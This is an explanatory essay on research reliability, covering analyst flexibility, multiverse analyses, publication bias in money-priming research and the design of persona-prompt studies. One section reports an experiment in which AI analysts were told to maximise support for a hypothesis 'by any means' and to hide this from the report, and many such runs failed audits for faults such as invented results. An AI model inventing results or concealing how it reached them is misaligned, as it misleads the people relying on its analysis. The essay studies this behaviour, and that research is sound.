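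Suppose a team expects a physics persona to raise accuracy, but accuracy falls in the first scoring. The team reads some replies and finds that the persona made the model explain itself at length, so the scoring program missed several correct answers. The team fixes the program, and the result becomes a gain. The fix was right, and the team ran only one corrected analysis. But if the first scoring had shown a gain, probably nobody would have read the replies, and any scoring errors that hurt the control prompt would have gone uncorrected.

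A research team checks for mistakes more carefully when a result contradicts its expectation than when a result supports it. The p-value doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if the team would have analysed the data the same way whatever the data showed. Preregistration helps by fixing the analysis plan in advance.

Researchers disagree about whether analysts' beliefs influence their choices. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the immigration project and reported that teams in favour of immigration estimated more positive effects than teams opposed to it. Five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. They argue that the original analysis missed ideology's effect because it adjusted for the teams' design decisions, through which ideology affects the result.

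Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected the error, the effect was no longer significant. The effect also disappeared when they used the outcome measure and weights from the original paper. Borjas and Breznau reject the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), so the evidence that ideology affects analysts' choices remains disputed.

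### AI analysts told to find support

Researchers can assign beliefs to a language model, whereas human teams bring their own. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) analyse three datasets under five personas. One dataset was the soccer data. Another came from a randomized trial of AI assistance in programming, and the models tested the hypothesis that assistance makes tasks take longer. The third came from American election surveys, and the models tested the hypothesis that people who watch more television news have policy positions that match their stated ideology more closely.

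Each AI analyst received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It cleaned the data, chose a statistical model, ran its own code and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full record of every run for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

| Persona | What the prompt conveyed | Runs that failed the audit |
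|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | No view of the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true, and the data should confirm it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximize support by any means and don't mention the exercise in the report | 57% |

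Models judged the hypothesis supported more often under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points on the television data and 66 on the programming data. The difference was in the same direction in all four models. But telling the model merely to believe or doubt the hypothesis had only a modest effect. On the soccer and programming data, the p-values under the negative and positive personas were practically the same as under the standard one.

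The large gaps came from instructions. The confirmation-seeking prompt told the model to try many transformations and subgroups, to prefer methods that strengthened the evidence, and to present the most supportive analysis it could defend as the main one. The stronger version added "I DONT CARE HOW". All five prompts opened by calling the model an expert statistician with a PhD, so the persona never varied. The experiment therefore shows that a model will search for a result when told to, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of the statistician persona.

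The audit reduced the gap but did not close it. The persona affected which runs passed, so the passing runs under different personas are not comparable groups. The audit rejected 29% of Qwen3 Coder's runs under the standard persona and over 80% under each confirmation-seeking one. O'Donnell and colleagues had the same difficulty when they looked separately at students who had not suspected a link between the professor task and the quiz. The auditor was also one of the four analysts, and its own runs failed least often overall, which may reflect better work or more lenient auditing of its own methods.

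More detailed instructions can narrow the spread of estimates. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the soccer project, their estimates clustered around that team's result, even though the analysts were free to depart from the method.

Some variation remains even when nobody steers the model toward a conclusion. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran each of 48 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature ten times on records of government appointments. Identical settings could produce different estimates, even at temperature zero, often because the models sorted records or handled missing values differently. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no significant relationship, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anyone using an AI assistant to analyse a persona experiment should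 therefore run the analysis more than once and avoid asking the assistant to show that the persona works.

### When a language model labels the data

Analysts make choices that influence the results before they run any statistics. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label texts for 37 research tasks, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

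The 31% error rate for the best models, mentioned in connection with prompt wording, is the average of two error rates. When the human labels showed no difference, 26% of the tests using GPT-4o's labels found one. When the human labels did show a difference, 32% of the tests missed it and 4% reversed it. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because the human labels also come from a sample and a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common close to the threshold but also occurred far from it.

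Researchers could nearly always get the answer they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Even among the seven best models, the figure was about 70%.

In one task, labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This can happen when the mistakes fall mostly in one of the two groups the researcher compares.

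A persona study can find a false effect if its classifier makes more errors on replies with a persona than on replies without one. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 replies of each kind, and each set contains 50 real refusals. The classifier catches all of them, but it also flags 38 ordinary replies as refusals in the persona set and 10 in the control set. It labels 97.6% of the replies correctly, yet the measured refusal rates are 8.8% with the persona and 6.0% without. The 2.8-point difference is statistically significant even though the true refusal rates are the same.

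### Scoring choices in a persona study

After choosing the persona wording and control prompt and collecting the replies, the researcher has at least six more decisions to make.

The first choice is how to extract the answer from the model's response. Hua and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods showed that this can matter a great deal. Matching a fixed pattern such as "Answer: B" takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it penalizes any persona that makes the model's responses wordier.

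Refusals are harder to score because the options measure different things. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with the control prompt. With a persona, it declines 10 questions and gets 66 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy with the persona is 66% if refusals count as wrong and 73% if they are excluded.

- If refusals count as wrong, accuracy falls from 70% to 66%, a loss of 4 points.
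- If the researcher drops refusals from the persona's score only, accuracy rises to 73.3%, a gain of 3.3 points.
- If the researcher drops the same 10 questions from both scores, and the control had 4 of them right, both prompts score 66 out of 90 and the effect is zero.

A user who needs an answer will care about the first result. The second is hard to defend because it compares different sets of questions. The third comes closer to measuring whether the persona affects knowledge, but only on questions the model answered.

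For open-ended replies, the researcher also has to choose a judge. Ji and colleagues' judges disagreed on whether personas made answers slightly more or slightly less correct. Researchers may also exclude questions, such as those with disputed answer keys. Baumann and colleagues similarly dropped texts on which human annotators disagreed. Such exclusions are reasonable if the researcher makes them without knowing which prompt they favour.

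The choice of statistical test changes the width of the interval, as the comparison of paired and unpaired standard errors showed. The method of pooling results across models can also change the headline result. Across Hu and colleagues' five models, expert personas lowered MMLU scores by a mean of 9.4 points and a median of 2.7, so the loss looks severe if a paper reports the mean and modest if it reports the median.

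### A hypothetical multiverse of 216 analyses

A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of such choices and reports all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and run the rest.

In the following hypothetical study, a team tests one expert persona on several models, using both multiple-choice and open questions. The persona effect is −1.5 points if the team chooses the first option in every row. The numbers in brackets show how much each alternative adds to that effect. For simplicity, the effects of several changes can be summed.

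| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Extracting multiple-choice answers | One fixed pattern (0); several patterns (+1.2); a language model reads the reply (+1.6) |
| Refusals | Count as wrong (0); drop the question for both prompts (+0.8) |
| Judge for open questions | Model A (0); majority of three models (+0.4); model B (+1.0) |
| Questions with a disputed answer | Keep (0); drop (+0.2) |
| Statistical test | Paired (standard error 0.6); paired, allowing for groups of related questions (0.8); unpaired (1.2) |
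| Pooling over models | Equal weights (0); more weight for precise estimates (+0.2) |

The choices can be combined in 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 216 ways. The estimated effects of the persona on accuracy range from −1.5 to 2.3 points, with a median of 0.5, and 150 of the 216 are positive. At the 5% level, 25 analyses show a significant gain, 3 a significant loss and 188 neither. One team could honestly report a significant loss of 1.5 points and another a significant gain of 2.3 from the same replies.

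A specification curve shows all this in one figure. The upper part plots the estimates from lowest to highest, each with its confidence interval. The lower part is a grid with a column for each analysis and a row for each option, and marks show which options each analysis used.

The reader can first look at where the curve crosses zero and how many intervals exclude zero. The grid then helps explain the results. An option hardly matters if its marks are spread evenly from left to right, but it matters a lot if they bunch at one end. In the hypothetical study, the marks for the single fixed pattern would bunch on the left, because 57 of its 72 estimates are negative. All 72 estimates are positive when a language model reads the replies. The team should therefore read some replies to find out what the fixed pattern missed, rather than argue about the average.

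Linde and colleagues found that the measure of similarity was one such influential choice in a study of children's friendships. They ran 324 analyses of the claim that children with similar levels of helpful behaviour are more likely to be friends. Half measured similarity by the absolute difference between two children's scores, and half by the squared difference. Only 47 analyses had an interval that excluded zero, of which 41 used the absolute difference and 6 the squared difference. By contrast, every estimate was positive in their 144 analyses of whether countries that trade more with China also report on it more.

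They also included a persona in a third multiverse, with 960 analyses of how German politicians present themselves, where one option was to give the labelling model an "expert coder" system prompt. The choice of labelling algorithm mattered much more than most other decisions. Some models often failed to return a usable label, and these failures were not spread evenly across political parties.

### Why the analyses don't get equal votes

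The number of non-significant results depends on which options the team listed. Adding a second unpaired test would produce 72 more without any new evidence. So 188 non-significant results out of 216 don't show that the persona probably does nothing.

Some options are also worse than others. If the team reads a sample of replies and finds that the fixed pattern misses correct answers mainly under the persona, it should drop that option. It should also drop the unpaired test, because both prompts had the same questions. If the questions come in related groups, the ordinary paired test is wrong too. If the team wants to know how often users get a correct answer, it has to count refusals as wrong. The table shows what remains after each step.

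| Analyses kept | Number | Range of estimates | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | −1.5 to 2.3 | 25 | 3 |
| Without the fixed pattern and the unpaired test | 96 | −0.3 to 2.3 | 25 | 0 |
| Only the test that allows for groups | 48 | −0.3 to 2.3 | 8 | 0 |
| Only with refusals counted as wrong | 24 | −0.3 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first step makes the persona look better and the later ones remove every significant result, so the conclusion depends heavily on the reasons for keeping or dropping each option. Linde and colleagues use a distinction from Del Giudice and Gangestad to make these choices. Equally good options belong in the same multiverse. If one option is better than another, the researcher should drop the worse one, and if they answer different questions, the researcher should report the analyses separately. This can be hard to apply. Linde and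 colleagues had trouble deciding whether different labelling algorithms were equally good, and the same uncertainty would arise with LLM judges.

Very large multiverses make the problem worse. Auspurg criticized one with 3.6 billion combinations because most were inferior and made sound results look fragile. A researcher can just as easily make any result look robust by adding thousands of nearly identical analyses.

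A specification curve also can't reveal a fault that all its analyses share. All 216 analyses use the same replies, so if the questions happened to favour the persona, the whole curve would move up, and a poor control prompt would affect every point on it.

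## Unpublished results and inflated averages

A specification curve shows how one team's choices affect its result, but readers see the curve only if the team publishes it. Researchers who find no persona effect may never write up the experiment, and if they do, reviewers may reject the paper. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when positive or significant results are more likely to be published than others. It can make a weak effect look strong even if every published study is free of mistakes.

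### How half a point becomes nearly five

Suppose an expert persona truly adds 0.5 points to accuracy, and many teams test it with a standard error of 2 points. A gain has to reach 3.92 points (1.96 standard errors) to be significant, and about 4.4% of the teams will get one that large. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be about 4.7 points.

The threshold of 3.92 points is (3.92 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.71 standard errors above the true effect. On a bell curve, the values beyond that point average 2.12 standard errors above the centre, so the published average is 0.5 + 2 × 2.12 = 4.74 points.

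The published average would be about 4.7 points if the persona had no effect and 5.0 points if it truly added 2 points, so a reader who saw only these published studies could hardly tell whether the persona helped.

Larger studies exaggerate less because smaller gains can reach significance in them. In the table, the true effect is still 0.5 points, and outcomes are assumed to differ on 10% of the questions.

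| Questions | Standard error (points) | Studies with a significant gain | Average published effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 4% | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 7% | 2.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 17% | 1.2 |
| 16,000 | 0.25 | 52% | 0.7 |

Most methods for detecting publication bias test for this pattern of larger effects in smaller studies, or for suspiciously few non-significant results. Psychologists have applied nearly all of these methods to money priming, the claim that reminders of money change how people think and behave.

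### Screensavers, banknotes and Monopoly money

*The Psychological Consequences of Money* (Vohs, Mead and Goode, 2006) reported nine experiments. In the first, participants unscrambled either phrases about money, such as "a high-paying salary", or neutral phrases, and then worked on a difficult puzzle. Those given the money phrases worked for an average of 314 seconds before asking for help, compared with 186 seconds for those given neutral phrases.

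In other experiments, people given money phrases spent 67 seconds helping a confused stranger and donated $0.77 to a student fund, while the neutral group spent 148 seconds and donated $1.34. People who had seen a screensaver of floating banknotes put two chairs farther apart before a conversation. Vohs and colleagues concluded that thinking of money makes people feel self-sufficient, so they ask for less help and give less.

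The reported statistics imply only 35 to 61 people per experiment. Four of the experiments compared just two groups, and all four had p-values between about 0.04 and 0.05. Real effects can produce four such p-values, but a strong effect would usually produce some that are much smaller.

*Mere Exposure to Money Increases Endorsement of Free-Market Systems and Social Inequality* (Caruso, Vohs and colleagues, 2013) extended the claim to political beliefs. In the first experiment, 30 adults read instructions on a screen whose background showed either a faint picture of $100 bills or a blurred version of it. They then rated statements such as "Most policies serve the greater good" on a 7-point scale. The money group averaged 4.96 and the control group 3.99, a difference of 0.80 standard deviations (p = 0.043).

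With 30 people, a difference smaller than about 0.75 standard deviations would not have been significant. Two more experiments, with 80 and 168 people, found effects of 0.51 and 0.44. As in the persona example, the effect shrank as the sample grew, although each experiment also used a different questionnaire.

### The replications and the missing results

Rohrer, Pashler and Harris (2015), in *Do subtle reminders of money change people's political views?*, repeated four of these experiments with much larger samples and found an average effect of 0.03 standard deviations. Many Labs, an earlier project by the organizers of Many Labs 2, had also repeated the first experiment, and only one of its 36 laboratories found the effect.

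In an account quoted in Neuroskeptic's blog post *Social Priming* (2015), Rohrer and colleagues say they also learned of results that the original papers had left out. Vohs and colleagues had not reported two other studies that showed no effect, or 19 measures that money priming did not change. Caruso and colleagues had not reported four other studies that showed no effect.

These omissions made the evidence look stronger than it was, but they can't explain all of that evidence. If money priming had no effect and each study had a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, the chance of at least five such results in nine studies would be about one in a million. Rohrer and colleagues also doubted that publication bias explained the findings of Caruso and colleagues.

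Flexible analysis could account for the difference. If choosing among measures and analyses had raised the chance of a false positive to 30% per study, at least five of nine studies would succeed about 10% of the time. Two of the five published studies did include unreported measures, but nobody has shown that flexibility on this scale produced the results.

Vohs (2015) replied in *Money Priming Can Change People's Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors* that researchers had run 165 money-priming experiments in 18 countries, and she listed dozens of supporting effects. She suggested that the replications failed because money means different things to different people. Three of the original experiments had tested University of Chicago students, who may associate money more closely with free markets because the university is famous for economics.

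Her own list weakens this explanation, because it includes effects in Polish children, French pedestrians and American managers. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, point this out and object to counting successes at all. A long list of significant results is weak evidence if nobody knows how many other results are missing.

### Funnel plots and regression

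A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, with the estimated effect on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise studies are at the top. Small studies' estimates vary more by chance, so if studies are published regardless of their results, the dots form a symmetrical funnel around the true effect. If small studies with weak results stay unpublished, one lower corner of the funnel is empty.

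Vadillo and colleagues found this gap in the original money-priming papers but no significant asymmetry in the replications. Many of the original and listed effects were also only just statistically significant, which is hard to explain without some form of selection.

Egger's test checks for asymmetry by fitting a line to the dots:

estimated effect = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

If b₁ is clearly above zero, less precise studies tend to report larger effects. The precision-effect test (PET) uses the same line to correct the average. Its estimate of the true effect is b₀, the predicted effect in a study with no sampling error.

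If a meta-analyst has equal numbers of published studies from each row of the persona table, an ordinary precision-weighted average would be 0.9 points and PET would give 0.1, while the true effect is 0.5. PET's estimate is too low because selection hardly affects very precise studies. The average published effect therefore levels off as the standard error approaches zero, but the straight line that PET fits keeps falling.

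A second version, PEESE, replaces the standard error with its square to allow for this flattening. Here it gives 0.7. Under the usual PET-PEESE rule, the analyst reports the PEESE estimate if PET's b₀ is significantly above zero and the PET estimate otherwise. Both estimates are closer to the true effect than 4.7, but neither is exact, even though this example has only one true effect and a simple form of selection.

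The method can fail badly when true effects differ. Suppose a persona truly adds 4 points on a small reasoning test, with a standard error of 2, and 1 point on a large knowledge test, with a standard error of 0.5, and that every team publishes its results. The line through these results has a slope of 2 and a b₀ of zero, so anyone using PET would attribute both real gains to publication bias. Researchers can create the same pattern by sensibly using larger samples when they expect smaller effects.

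### The p-curve

The p-curve uses only significant results, so missing non-significant studies don't affect it. If there is no effect, p-values between 0 and 0.05 are all equally likely, so half of the significant ones will be below 0.025. If there is an effect, small p-values are more common. In studies with 80% power, about 89% of the significant gains have p-values below 0.025.

In the persona example with a standard error of 2 points, the share would be only 53%. An analyst would need nearly 2,000 significant results to reliably distinguish 53% from 50%, so a flat p-curve may mean either that an effect doesn't exist or that the studies were far too small to measure it.

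Vadillo and colleagues got mixed results when they analyzed the p-values from money priming studies. One test showed significantly more small p-values than chance would produce, but this was largely due to three very small ones. A simpler count of p-values above and below 0.025 showed no significant difference. They estimated the average power of the studies at 18%.

When true effects differ, the p-curve mostly reflects the strong ones. Suppose half of all persona tests have no true effect and the other half have 80% power. About 97% of the significant gains will come from the second half. The p-curve will correctly show that some personas work, but the effect size calculated from it will be close to that of the personas that work, which is about twice the average for all personas tested.

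### Selection models

A selection model estimates the true effects and the chance of publication together. A simple version has three unknowns: the average true effect, how much true effects vary, and how likely a non-significant result is to appear compared with a significant one. Software searches for the values that make the published results most probable.

Suppose 1,000 persona studies each have a true effect of 0.5 points and a standard error of 2. About 44 will find a significant gain and 956 will not. If all 44 are published but only 96 of the others are, the published average is 1.7 points. An analyst who knew that the other results had a one-in-ten chance of publication could count each published one ten times, bringing the average back to 0.5. The selection model has to estimate that chance from the published results alone.

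For the original money-priming papers and the effects listed by Vohs, the best-fitting models implied that results with p-values above 0.1 were almost never included. Vadillo and colleagues caution that such severe selection makes the true effect hard to estimate, because there are few non-significant results from which to reconstruct the missing ones.

These models allow true effects to vary but usually assume that they follow a bell curve. If a persona helps a lot on some tasks and not at all on others, the results may form two clusters, and the model can wrongly treat the gap between them as a sign of missing studies.

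Vadillo and colleagues also compared the original papers' success rate with their statistical power. Of the results in those papers, 86% were significant, although the studies had on average only a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Vadillo and colleagues found signs of bias with all these methods, but the conclusion depends partly on how analysts apply them. FORRT's *Selection bias, vote counting, and money-priming effects* records a 2022 reanalysis that reproduced some of the findings and not others, depending on which studies and methods it included.

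### The gap between preregistered and other studies

In *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming*, Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019) collected 246 experiments, 100 of them unpublished. They found the unpublished ones by writing to researchers, posting calls for data and searching conference programmes. The table gives average effects, in standard deviations, for overlapping groups of these experiments.

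| Experiments | Number | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | 0.31 | 0.26 to 0.36 |
| Published | 146 | 0.42 | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Unpublished | 100 | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Preregistered | 47 | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| Measured behaviour | 42 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.85 |
| Measured something else, such as attitudes | 200 | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.28 |

Preregistration alone cannot explain the whole gap between 0.42 and 0.01. Of the 47 preregistered experiments, 38 measured support for the existing social system, as did the 30-person study by Caruso and colleagues. The evidence against an effect on that measure is therefore very strong. Only one preregistered experiment measured behaviour, so the table provides much less evidence about whether money makes people less helpful.

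One group of studies still looked promising. In 13 laboratory experiments, researchers had people handle money, for example by counting banknotes, and then measured their behaviour. Counting banknotes is a much more obvious cue than a faint background picture. The average effect was 0.92, and a selection model reduced it only to 0.77, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.46. Three tests found no publication bias, but such tests have little power with 13 studies. Lodder and colleagues call for large preregistered replications of this design.

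Because true effects varied widely across the 246 experiments, Lodder and colleagues preferred selection models to methods based on p-values and also analysed groups of similar experiments separately. But some of these groups had only five to seven experiments.

Caruso, Shapira and Landy (2017), in *Show Me the Money*, searched for moderators more directly by varying them in three new preregistered experiments with 4,649 people. According to Lodder and colleagues, none of the five ways of reminding people of money had a consistent effect. Caruso had led the 2013 study, so hostility from replicators is a poor explanation for this result.

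### Published averages against large replications

Money priming is one of several such cases. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examined 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the effects, and the meta-analytic estimates were almost three times as large on average. Three methods of correcting for bias did not improve the meta-analytic estimates much.

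Publication bias doesn't seem to have caused the whole gap between meta-analyses and replications, so the gap alone doesn't show that the corrections are useless. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, tested this with a worst-case analysis. They discarded every significant result in the predicted direction, because the remaining results can't have been published for being significant in that direction. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but in 8 of the 13 meta-analyses they could test, the effect was still larger than in the replication.

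Lewis and colleagues suspect that some true effects differ because original researchers adapt their materials to their participants. In one original study, British students imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the large replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the group to imagine, although the sites were in nine countries where levels of prejudice probably differed.

The worst-case analysis assumes that selection for publication depends only on whether a result is significant, but researchers may also publish a nonsignificant result more readily when its p-value is 0.07 than when it is 0.70. The models fitted to money priming studies suggested this kind of selection. Publication bias could therefore explain more of the difference than Lewis and colleagues allow.

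They also found that effects with larger meta-analytic estimates tended to be larger in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. So a meta-analysis may be a fair guide to which effects are stronger, even when it overestimates all of them.

Selection is also visible when ordinary papers are compared with Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish after reviewing the plan and before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because many Registered Reports replicate findings that people already doubted. Even so, without selection, psychologists would need remarkably good hypotheses and very high statistical power to find support 96%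 of the time.

### What is known about persona studies

Luz de Araujo and colleagues' review of 21 papers is the best available starting point for persona prompts. In October 2024, they searched the ACL Anthology, an online library of research on language technology, and found 170 papers that matched "persona" or "role-play". They kept the nine that used personas to improve performance and found 12 more by following citations.

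This method only finds researchers who thought personas were worth writing about, so it misses teams that tried "You are an expert in physics", saw no gain and deleted the sentence. Such failures are probably more common than unpublished priming experiments, because trying a persona takes minutes and requires no participants.

The review describes the papers but does not average their effects or estimate how many results are missing. The persona experiments covered in earlier sections don't do this either, since each team analysed its own data. There is good reason to suspect that the gains are inflated, but this work gives no figure for the inflation comparable to the one for money priming.

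Card and colleagues found low statistical power in GLUE comparisons, but this is only indirect evidence about selective publication in machine learning more broadly. Low power makes selective publication more harmful, but it does not show how often researchers publish selectively.

The 21 papers would also be hard to combine. Several lack a no-persona control, and 15 tested only OpenAI models, often in unidentified versions. At least one used a stronger model to process the persona's answers, which mixes the benefit of the persona with that of the stronger model. Even papers with a proper control may report only two accuracy scores, which aren't enough to calculate the paired standard error needed for funnel plots and selection models.

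Persona studies also share test questions, whereas priming studies don't share participants. If the questions in MMLU happen to favour expert personas, every study that uses MMLU will share that bias. Ten such studies would look like ten independent confirmations, and their funnel plot could be perfectly symmetrical despite the shared bias.

True effects also differ widely across models and tasks, and benchmark size tends to vary with the type of task. For example, Luz de Araujo and colleagues' smallest task was a set of logic puzzles and their largest a set of maths questions. If personas help more with puzzles, a funnel plot would be lopsided even if no studies were missing.

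For an open model, running the missing comparisons again is often easier than correcting the published average.

### When a null result is the news

Publication bias can favour null or negative results as well as gains. Once companies and prompting guides recommend expert personas, a paper showing that they do nothing, or do harm, becomes more interesting than one reporting another small improvement. When Zheng and colleagues reversed their conclusion, they retitled their paper to announce the lack of benefit. The new title shows that a null result can be a paper's main attraction, though this doesn't make the result wrong.

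Suppose journals in the persona example publish only significant effects, whether gains or losses. With a true effect of 0.5 points and a standard error of 2, about three-quarters of the published studies would report gains, averaging 4.7 points, and one-quarter would report losses, averaging 4.6. Readers would see large effects in opposite directions and start looking for moderators, even though the true effect was the same half-point gain in every study.

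Favoring null results would create a different problem, because small studies produce them easily. About 94% of the studies in this example would find no significant effect. An estimated gain of 0.5 points would have a 95% interval from −3.4 to 4.4, which includes gains that many users would want. The preregistered money-priming experiments are convincing because their interval is narrow, and a null result for a persona needs a similarly narrow one.

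The order of publication can also mislead. Early papers tend to report that a new technique works, and critics later gain attention by showing that it doesn't. Kong and colleagues reported large gains in 2023, and several later teams found little benefit or some harm. Better tests and newer models could explain that shift, but so could a change in which results seemed surprising enough to publish.

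## Designing a persona study that could settle the question

### Kahneman's letter

In September 2012, the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman emailed social priming researchers to warn them of "a train wreck looming". He had told readers of his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that they had no choice but to accept the main conclusions of priming studies. In the email, printed in full in Decision Science News' *Kahneman on the storm of doubts surrounding social priming research*, he still called himself "a general believer" and doubted that newcomers had the skill to replicate such delicate experiments.

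Kahneman therefore asked researchers who believed in priming to replicate one another's work. Five established laboratories would each choose a recent priming effect that they trusted. Laboratory B would repeat A's study, C would repeat B's, and so on, with A repeating E's. Each replicating laboratory would send someone to watch the original procedure, and the original laboratory would send someone to check the replication. They would test enough people for adequate statistical power, record every detail, share the data and commit beforehand to publishing the results. He thought that four successes out of five would restore the field's reputation.

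The visits would have made it hard to blame a failure on incompetence. But the laboratories would have picked their own most reliable effects, so even five successes would have been weak evidence for the rest of the literature.

*Nature* reported on the letter a week later, in Yong's *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act*. Norbert Schwarz, one of the recipients, told Yong that he would take part if the whole field adopted the scheme, but not if it singled out one area. Kahneman recalled in a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, that there were "essentially no takers". He concluded that the researchers believed their findings but were not sure they could repeat them.

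In 2017, Replication Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* examined 31 studies from the articles cited in Kahneman's chapter on priming. All 31 had significant results, although their median estimated power was only 57%. If each study had a 57% chance of a significant result, the chance of all 31 being significant would be about one in 37 million.

Kahneman accepted the criticism in a comment under the post, and he confirmed to Retraction Watch that he had written it. His main admission became the title of its article, *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies*. He had been impressed that so many laboratories agreed, but he now saw that small studies of a real effect must sometimes fail, so their unanimous success suggested that failures were missing. He still believed that cues can prime actions, but no longer that the effects were as large or robust as his chapter had suggested.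 A run of small persona studies that all report gains would likewise suggest missing failures.

### Four methods and the errors they prevent

In **preregistration**, researchers write down their hypothesis, materials, exclusions and main analysis before collecting data, and deposit the plan in a public registry that records the date. They then run the study, report every planned analysis and label anything else as exploratory. This prevents them from choosing an analysis because they like its result.

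Persona researchers can easily defeat the purpose of preregistration, because they can test the model before they register. They could try fifty prompts and then preregister the one that worked. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template in which researchers report how many prompts and which models they tried beforehand. They also provide the exact prompts, the model versions, the judge's instructions and the rule for refusals. Researchers can still lie on the template, but they can no longer leave out their earlier trials by oversight.

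With **Registered Reports**, reviewers assess a study's question, methods and planned analyses before any data exist. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, which Chambers and Tzavella (2021) call in-principle acceptance. After the researchers collect the data, reviewers assess the completed paper. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* also requires at least 80% power and guidelines for interpreting the possible results. The main benefit is less publication bias, since editors decide before they know the outcome. Reviewers can also object to a bad control prompt while the researchers can still change it.

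In a **multi-laboratory replication**, many teams carry out the same procedure, as in the professor-priming project. This provides a larger sample and shows whether a result depends on one team. In a persona study, each laboratory should write its own personas, questions and scoring programs under common rules, because these are what differ between persona studies.

In an **adversarial collaboration**, researchers with opposing views agree on a study and on what each side predicts, then run it together or hand it to a neutral team. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig chose Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, as arbiter. Their published rules made the arbiter responsible for keeping records, because adversaries later argue about what they predicted. Both sides had to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive, and each could propose another experiment afterwards.

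This method addresses a bias that preregistration does not. Kahneman thinks researchers unknowingly choose experiments likely to support their theories, whereas an opponent pushes for experiments that might contradict them. But he found that people rarely changed their minds. He joked that researchers gain 15 IQ points when they get an unwelcome result, because they suddenly see why the test was unfair. The record of predictions is therefore useful mostly to people outside the dispute.

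Some AI researchers have begun to work this way:

- For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers fixed the prompts and pass criteria before testing three models. Their software stopped the run if a company returned a different model from the one they had named.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, set numerical bounds for 13 outcomes before a single run on the test data. Nine came out exactly as specified, and readers can see which four did not.
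- *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) had a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation from the plan made every claim "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, and the researchers applied the rule.

The last rule may be too strict for general use, because a trivial change can invalidate all of a study's conclusions. Vaccaro would accept deviations that researchers disclose and justify. Either approach is better than not telling readers about the change.

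### A test of expert personas

Suppose two teams disagree about whether expert personas raise factual accuracy. They write a Registered Report together, and a third team with no stake in the answer runs the study. The two teams first make the claim precise: telling a model that it is an expert in a question's field raises the share of factual questions it answers correctly. They then agree on the following design.

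| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Questions | 10,000 new short-answer questions, 1,000 in each of ten fields |
| Personas | 100 wordings, drawn at random from a pool written by both sides |
| Models | Two open models with saved weights, and the next eligible release from each of four companies |
| Main control prompt | The question with an empty system prompt |
| Other control prompts | A sentence naming the field; an expert in an unrelated field |
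| Main result | Average persona effect over the six models, each with equal weight |
| End of data collection | When every model has answered every question once with each type of prompt |

Each persona is a template such as "You are an expert in {field}". Each question gets one of the 100 templates, and each template is used for 100 questions, ten from each field. Drawing the templates at random prevents either side from picking its favourite wordings.

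The neutral team removes any template that also tells the model how to work, for example by asking it to check its answer. Salomon and colleagues similarly searched their librarian's biography for words about code, length or behaviour. Anyone who believes only long, immersive personas work has to say so at this stage, because the result won't apply to that view.

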